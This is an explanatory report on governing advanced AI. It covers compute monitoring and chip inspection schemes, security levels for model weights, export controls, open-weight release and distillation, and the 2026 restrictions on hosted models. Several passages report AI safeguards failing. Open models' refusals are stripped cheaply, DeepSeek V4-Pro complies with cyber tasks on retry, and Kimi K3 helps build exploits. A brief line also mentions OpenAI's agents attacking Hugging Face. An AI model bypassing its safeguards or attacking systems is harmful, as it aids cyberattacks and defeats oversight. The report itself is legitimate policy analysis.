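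It would also meet more resistance abroad. After American politicians called for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors, hidden ways to bypass their security. Nvidia denies this, and software experts think the company could add location checks without weakening security. A Chinese buyer would still have to trust American software or be able to inspect it.

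### Measuring how much a data centre computes

Once inspectors have found the chips, they can estimate the amount of computing from the electricity the chips use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws about 25 megawatts, would take about 15 days at 40% of top speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In a week at full power, it could not reach the threshold by itself unless it ran much more efficiently, but in three months it could train six models that each used that much computing. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so inspectors must also know which chips the cluster contains.

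Existing electricity meters can measure a data centre's power use, and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But like AI training, a climate simulation or a financial model can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

Inspectors can combine power readings with data on network traffic and how hard each processor is working. In one set of tests, software using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even so, if large training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag nine or ten training runs, but also about 50 other jobs. No one has systematically tested the software against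 customers who deliberately disguise their work.

A counter inside each chip would measure computing directly. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a dishonest owner might interfere with them. Engineers have proposed more secure designs. One would spread 10,000 small security circuits over the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have enough room for protection against known attacks.

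The main alternative puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in or out. One case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single flaw could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published measurements of how much this design would slow the chip.

### Matching a chip's memory to a training record

Even an exact count of operations would not show what the chips had been working on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out. Shavit assumes that a developer would break a rule only if it expected to get away with it, so the scheme needs to make detection likely rather than prevent every violation.

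A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds part of the weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip and copies those weights to the owner's storage. In Shavit's examples, this happens about once every ten days. The timing must be random, or the owner could swap in false weights just before each copy.

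The firmware also computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits that identifies the data, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The chip stores the hash where the chip's owner cannot alter it, or sends it to a server the inspector trusts.

The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages. When an inspector finds a hash of model weights on a chip, the developer must supply the record of the run that produced them. The inspector then checks that training according to this record would have produced those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would repeat only selected parts. Even if the developer were honest, the results would differ slightly, because large training runs are not perfectly reproducible.

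If the record is genuine, it shows how much compute the developer used, what data went into the model and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. An inspector could also test the finished model's abilities. If the developer cannot supply a matching record, the inspector has reason to suspect a violation.

Developers will not want to hand over their data and weights, which are valuable trade secrets. Shavit suggests that developers give the inspector only hashes of the records, and that both sides run the checks on neutral computers they both trust. Cryptographers can also prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, but their methods are much too slow for the largest models.

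Nobody has yet proved that the checks would catch every false record a developer could invent. Shavit thinks a false record that passed would be very hard to invent, because even a small part of a model's weights can take an enormous number of different values, and the true record leads almost exactly to the values on the chip. But Shavit's paper presents the checking method as an open research problem, and the problem was still open when Ansari reviewed the field in 2026.

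### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip, because one incriminating chip from each forbidden run is enough. If a fraction *q* of the chips carry evidence of the run, the number of random inspections needed to find at least one with probability *p* is

*n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)*

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a year to perform about 10²⁵ operations. Running at full speed, it would need 314 chips, or about 0.3% of its stock. Inspectors look at each chip's past month. A chip that saves a copy every ten days on average has a 95% chance of having saved at least one in that time, so *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a copy from the secret run, is about 0.003. For a 90% chance of catching the company, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year. The company could use more chips for a shorter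 time, but Shavit calculates that this would barely change its chance of being caught.

Companies could also pool their chips, especially if their government told them to. An international body would therefore have to treat the whole world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimated that with ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, the body would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If one person could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

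Smaller runs are harder to find. Enforcing MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ training operations would require about ten times as many inspections, and therefore more than 2,300 inspectors. The calculation also assumes that the forbidden run reaches twice the limit, because a copy saved before the run passed the limit doesn't show a violation. Inspectors could allow for this by looking for runs half as large, which would require twice as many inspections.

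Inspectors would also have to act quickly. On Shavit's figures, they would have a good chance of discovering a training run within 30 days of its end, but by then the developer could have copied the weights many times. To stop a run before it finished, they would need to look for runs that had so far used only a fraction of the permitted amount of computing.

### Inspectors in the data centre

Shavit would have inspectors check each selected chip's serial number to confirm that the owner had not secretly sold it. They would also read the stored hashes and look for damage to the chip or its packaging. A company that did not want inspectors in its data centre could send its servers to a neutral site after removing the parts that hold confidential data.

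Such intrusive checks have a precedent in the START arms treaties, under which Russia let Americans make random inspections of its missiles in return for the same access to theirs. Visits to data centres need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff time and show nothing about what happens between visits. Ansari also cites a framework for AI audits whose strictest level, with short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

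In Ansari's view, a chip does not have to be tamper-proof. For companies and criminals, it may be enough if cheating costs more than complying. A government with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips but could hardly do so on thousands, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could be in every chip of that type.

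Two groups of chips would escape Shavit's scheme. The first is chips that companies bought before the necessary security features were built in. Governments may be unable to adapt these chips or even find them. If the estimated 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two days at 40% of top speed. But they are probably scattered among many buyers, and older chips matter less as newer ones get faster.

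The other group is chips that do different work, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring until a reliable method can distinguish such work from training. The scheme could then show that no forbidden training took place on the monitored chips, but the owner could have done it on the exempt ones.

### Chips that need permission to run

Other proposals would make the chip itself enforce a limit. RAND researchers have described a scheme called offline licensing, in which each chip needs a valid digital licence and falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or allow a chip only a set number of operations before its owner had to apply again. Intel already sells processors with features it can switch on after purchase.

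This would fill a gap in location checks, which might show BIS that a chip was in China but could not get it back. But an agency with this power could also switch off chips that a foreign government had bought lawfully. A stolen signing key or a software fault could shut down chips in many data centres at once. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the United States so much power over them. Some researchers have suggested requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve each licence, but nobody has worked out what should happen if one of them failed to respond.

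A less drastic design would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with others. BIS once asked for comments on a proposal to keep connections below one gigabyte per second, except among a small group of approved chips. The H800s that DeepSeek used connect at 400 times that speed. Owners could still use their chips for small jobs, but training a large model the usual way would be very slow. No published study has worked out which limit would stop such training and still leave chips useful for scientific work.

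### Training spread over many sites

Limits on connections would lose much of their effect if developers learned to train models over slow ones. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, had to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. A training run spread over many small data centres would also be harder to spot from its electricity use.

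So far these models are small. Training one with 10 billion weights on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on would take about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Mueller, a critic of compute controls whom Ansari cites, thinks AI computing is no different from other distributed computing, and that governing it would therefore require controlling practically all networked computers.

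This change would weaken random inspections less than it would weaken power monitoring. Shavit's method looks for evidence on individual chips, so it matters little whether the chips are in one building or fifty, provided inspectors know about them all. A complete register of chips therefore becomes more important, and it is practical for new chips because few factories make advanced ones.

### What exists today

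Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. "Deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering remains. Mechanisms that "require research" seem possible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The ratings are one author's assessment of published work.

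| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Cloud companies' records; recognising training by cooperative customers; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud companies refusing service; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registers | Digital certificates using existing security features | Limits on cluster size outside the chip; wider controls on chip production |
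| Requires research | Secure operation counters in chips | Proof of training such as Shavit's; confidential proof of what software ran; sealed monitoring processors; certificates that resist attack by governments | Off-switches; remote disabling; training licences enforced by chips |
| Speculative | | Approval of training runs by several parties' digital keys | Limits on connections built into chips |

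A government can use most of the deployable mechanisms on companies within its own borders, where it can demand records and punish lies. An international agreement would depend more on mechanisms that still need research, because each side would expect the other's government to help hide violations. For example, an outsider can verify which software an H100 chip is running, but Ansari reports that this did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs.

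Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated and harder to control. A treaty on training would also leave inference largely unchecked. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds no adequate mechanism for monitoring or limiting inference when a state with advanced capabilities runs the model itself.

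One advantage of a treaty over export controls is that a country would get something in return for accepting inspections. China gains nothing by helping the United States find smuggled chips, but Shavit suggests that the two governments could agree on permitted uses for restricted chips, and that the United States could relax its export controls if it could verify that Chinese companies complied. An agreement in the next few years would have to rely mainly on chip registers, power readings and visits to data centres. These could show whether a country's declared clusters stayed within a size limit, but not reliably what it was training on them.

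## Who may hold, copy or publish a model's weights?

Chip registers and inspections could show a government who is able to train a large model, but not where the finished model goes. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, but a slightly less precise version, with one byte per weight, runs on a single server with eight. The US rental rule of November 2026 does not apply below 758 H100s.

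Controls on computing power do much less to stop someone who has a copy of a model than someone who wants to train one. They still limit how widely the holder of a copy can use it, but a criminal group may need only one server. To keep a model from such a group, its developer has to protect the weights from theft, and someone has to decide whether the developer may send them abroad or publish them.

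### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the best-known scale for protecting weights. Each of the scale's five levels corresponds to the most capable attacker that a developer's defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
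| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

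Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes the report and counts 38 kinds of attack in it. Irregular is a security firm run by one of the report's co-authors. The report estimates how feasible each attack would be for each type of attacker. A developer has to defend against every attack that the type of attacker it has chosen to guard against could carry out, because a thief needs only one to work.

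Most of the recommended defences limit access. A developer can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people and programs read them, and encrypt them even while chips are using them. The size of the file also helps. If a server could send out at most one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 34 days to extract 810 gigabytes, which would give the developer time to notice. But as SecurityWeek noted in 2024, the report expressed doubt that current methods could secure future, more complex models that have to interact with the internet.

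Developers rarely say publicly which level they have reached. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research, but these recommendations don't show how good the company's defences are now. In May 2025, Anthropic said that its strengthened security should stop sophisticated attackers other than states, though not the most skilled insiders. That would be close to SL3, but nobody outside the company has published a full check. Anthropic found more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems during its pause in late 2026, which suggests that it still had a lot to fix.

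A company could comply with either the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model's weights. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk but does not specify a level. Under the Code of Practice, a company chooses which attackers it intends to withstand, though these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

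The Code also drops its security requirements for any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The exemption also means that companies must protect fewer closed models each time a better open-weight model is released.

A rival with plenty of chips may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer trained them. A group with few chips needs the weights themselves, because it can do little with stolen methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to knowledge of training methods and identifies 44 kinds of attack on it. RAND considers this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, and because it exists in many documents and many people's heads. RAND also says most frontier developers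 "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower levels, which shows how little outsiders know about what developers do.

### The American export control on weights

In January 2025 the United States tried to control model weights the way it controlled advanced chips. Its Diffusion Rule set chip quotas and created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier places, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

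A cloud company might also train a model for a foreign customer, who would then download it. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* classed it as a warning sign if a supplier helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in certain listed countries. The supplier would then have to look more closely at the transaction.

Classification 4E091 did not cover weights that were freely available to the public. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in Brazil, but could have posted the same file online for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. BIS judged at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks, and no known open-weight model had used 10²⁶ operations. US export law also generally does not restrict published information, partly because doing so raises the same free-speech problems as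 earlier encryption cases. The control therefore depended on developers wanting to keep their weights secret, as most leading American developers do because they earn money by selling access.

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the control on weights was never tested in practice before BIS repealed it in November 2026. Joe Khawam, a lawyer writing for *Lawfare*, still sees a role for export law. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can work only at the right points in the chain, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

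### The benefits of open weights

A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own computers without sending patient data to an AI company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists this among several benefits of open-weight models. Users can adapt the model to a specific task and pay only for the computing. Researchers can study its weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of the institute's own.

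An open model also gives its users some independence from suppliers, because no one else can disable a copy already on their own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam describes.

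Price matters too. A congressional report of November 2026 found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones (summarised in Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests (measured in tokens) on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but its figures also leave out companies that run models privately. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

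Both defenders and attackers can use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more.

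### The risks of publishing them

Publishing a model's weights is risky mainly because it is irreversible. A developer that later finds a dangerous flaw can release a better version, but people who prefer the flawed one can keep it.

Safeguards also give little protection after publication, because users can often remove them cheaply, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In AISI's tests, the leading open models' safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a cyber task, but it usually complied when the testers simply tried again. In a joint British and American evaluation that The Decoder reported, Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) without any resistance.

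Open models are now good enough for this to matter. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. A developer of a hosted model might have noticed such requests and cut off the account.

Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, thinks Delangue overstates defenders' advantage. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope.

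The case for publishing a model's weights is strong for everyday abilities such as translation and summarising, where openness brings the greatest benefits and misuse would do limited damage. It is much weaker for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a mistaken release could not be undone and cheaper translation would not make up for the harm. The same model can have both kinds of ability, so publishing its weights for everyday uses can also release the dangerous ones.

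### Rules in the United States and the EU

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined the question for President Biden in 2024. It asked how much risk open weights added beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if those signs appeared.

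The EU gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

Few open models seem to reach that point through training compute alone. Epoch AI estimates, in the data behind its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, all below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a fifth of the compute used for the original GPT-4 but scores about 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index of ability. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold individually.

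In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged developers to publish weights. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary government testing before release. The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that it excludes American open-weight models, although the government might ask to test one after a breakthrough. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a test before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

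The US government is more concerned with who publishes the weights. The administration has considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, which such a rule would likely target, said it uses only a limited number of them and runs them through approved American providers. The November congressional report recommended that the United States also support its own open models. Uren agrees but finds the report vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models. American open models could reduce dependence on China, but they would not reduce the risk that criminals misuse open weights.

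### China's proposed licences

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government has more power over future releases than any other government. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register transfers of these technologies immediately, even those already under way.

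According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China's draft rule would require a licence to export the weights and private technical details of a large model that passes any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or number of requests. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which covers only models that were also trained on data important to national security or public safety.

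As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Only four, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights. The limit on weights therefore affects Chinese developers sooner than the limit on compute. It would also be easier to avoid, because a developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but depends on which ranking officials use.

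These controls are probably less strict than they look. Weights already in the public domain would remain free of controls, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which would let exports go ahead upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Selling access over the internet would not count as an export, but installing a covered model on servers abroad would. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then published models openly within a week of the announcement.

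Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI, thinks it is unclear what automatic approval will mean in practice. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Colville told the *South China Morning Post* the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Even an automatic licence creates a procedure that officials could later use to refuse approval. But for now, neither Beijing nor Washington seems to want to stop open publication.

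### How far behind are open models?

If open models soon match closed ones, keeping weights secret only delays the spread of an ability. Epoch AI has measured this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

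The estimated gap depends on how certain one wants to be that the open model has caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had an index score of 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But each score has a margin of error of several points, and Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

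The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models, and the index cannot include those.

Cyber abilities are a better guide to one of the main dangers. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

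AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had only a small set of them. The results also do not show whether a model got stuck because it lacked cyber skills or because it could not carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. These results do not show a steady trend, partly because a single new release can change the gap by months.

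Withholding weights therefore seems to delay open models from matching closed ones by roughly four to seven months at present. In that time, a software company with early access to the best closed model can repair many flaws, but a government could hardly develop and stockpile a vaccine. The delay might be longer for the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026, since its results do not show whether open models will match it as quickly.

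Once an open model catches up, it is also likely to be cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Smaller models take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that those able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

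### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, the company sends many questions to one model, the teacher, records the answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The records are most useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the results.

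Developers also openly use their own models' output to train other models. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its R1 reasoning model. It reported that one of the resulting models, with 32 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a company $50,000 at $25 per million tokens. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them once would take about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 2 billion tokens), less than a seven-thousandth of the compute in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. The 758 H100s at the American rental limit could do it in under half an hour, at 40% of top speed. Such a small job would never reach a compute threshold.

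The company still needs a good student model, and training one takes far more compute. The student also learns only what the teacher's outputs contain. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trails American models on difficult exploits. This would make sense if the teachers refused to answer questions about exploits, but it is still a guess.

American developers claim that Chinese competitors use distillation on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says the company again reported industrial-scale attempts in October.

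Anthropic can see its own account records, so it is well placed to notice unusual use. But outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The number of messages also does not show how much the student models improved. DeepSeek's small share of the messages suggests that distillation from Claude cannot explain most of its progress, though DeepSeek might have distilled other models or used accounts that Anthropic missed.

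Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, accused China in April of stealing American developers' intellectual property in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. Reuters reported that the government had still not punished any Chinese AI company by November. Sanctions might make it harder for a company to buy access openly, but they would do little to stop one that already uses false accounts.

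Others could copy a model's abilities through distillation even if its developer met SL5, because distillation uses the answers that customers pay for. The developer can look for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic has also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which can be used to extract the reasoning. Selling no access is the surest defence, but few companies can afford that for long. If distillation accounts for much of open models' progress, withholding a new model altogether should delay them more than keeping only its weights secret, though nobody has measured how much more.

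### Testing before publication

A developer can reduce the risk of a mistake by releasing a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Today a developer would more likely offer a hosted version first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring.

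The first stage cannot reveal everything, because users know that the developer is watching and someone planning an attack may wait for the weights. Outside testers also need access early enough to affect the decision to publish. In July 2026, however, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights.

A test of an open model should also assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. It found that even this version stayed below the level of ability it classed as high-risk, and added only a little to what other open models could already do in biology. Testing such a version is more informative than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests, because the retrained model is closer to what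 a skilled attacker would have. But a developer can only try the methods it knows, and people will keep finding better ones after publication.

Comparing a model with those already available can also allow many small increases in danger to add up to a large one, since each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last open one. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, although it would sometimes block a model that added little danger by itself.

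Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts. However, they could still use the information when someone included it in a question, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up much of what was removed. The method is also less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because finding and fixing software flaws requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting them.

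## Can a government decide who uses a hosted model?

The developer of a hosted model can choose who uses it and which requests it answers. In 2026 two American developers used this control to keep their models' strongest cyber abilities from the general public. Then, in June, the US government ordered one of them to shut out every foreigner.

### Restrictions that developers chose

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. The partners were meant to use it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before the technology became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic calls the programme Project Glasswing, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

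On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, for defensive work. The main check on its use is Anthropic's decision about which organisations to trust, made before anyone logs in.

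Fable 5 was open to ordinary customers, so Anthropic checks their requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like preparation for a cyberattack. They also block ambiguous requests, such as a search for software flaws, and many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

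OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and a programme called Daybreak is meant to give more users access with looser safeguards. OpenAI reserves the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

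Choosing customers and filtering requests fail in different ways. An approved organisation may have a dishonest employee or lose a password. A filter misses some attackers and turns away some honest customers. For example, a hospital's security team that is not on the approved list gets the filtered model, which may refuse to look for flaws in the hospital's own software. The developer makes all these choices, and an excluded hospital has no regulator to appeal to.

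### An order that created no licence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released the two models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

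The order also provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The review therefore comes before even a limited release like the one for Glasswing. The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had pushed for this clause because he feared that the biggest developers would end up controlling their regulator, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the clause covers only powers that the order itself might create. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used its authority over exports ten days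 later.

### From 12 June to 1 July

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere outside the United States, or to any foreign national inside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its other models available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the shutdown as the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

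Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, Tech Policy Press reports. Slaughter and May puts the number of approved US organisations and government agencies at more than 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had the stronger safeguards.

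The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations at first. Anthropic was still working with the government on admitting more partners, including foreign ones, so officials kept some influence over its choice of customers after the formal controls ended.

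In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

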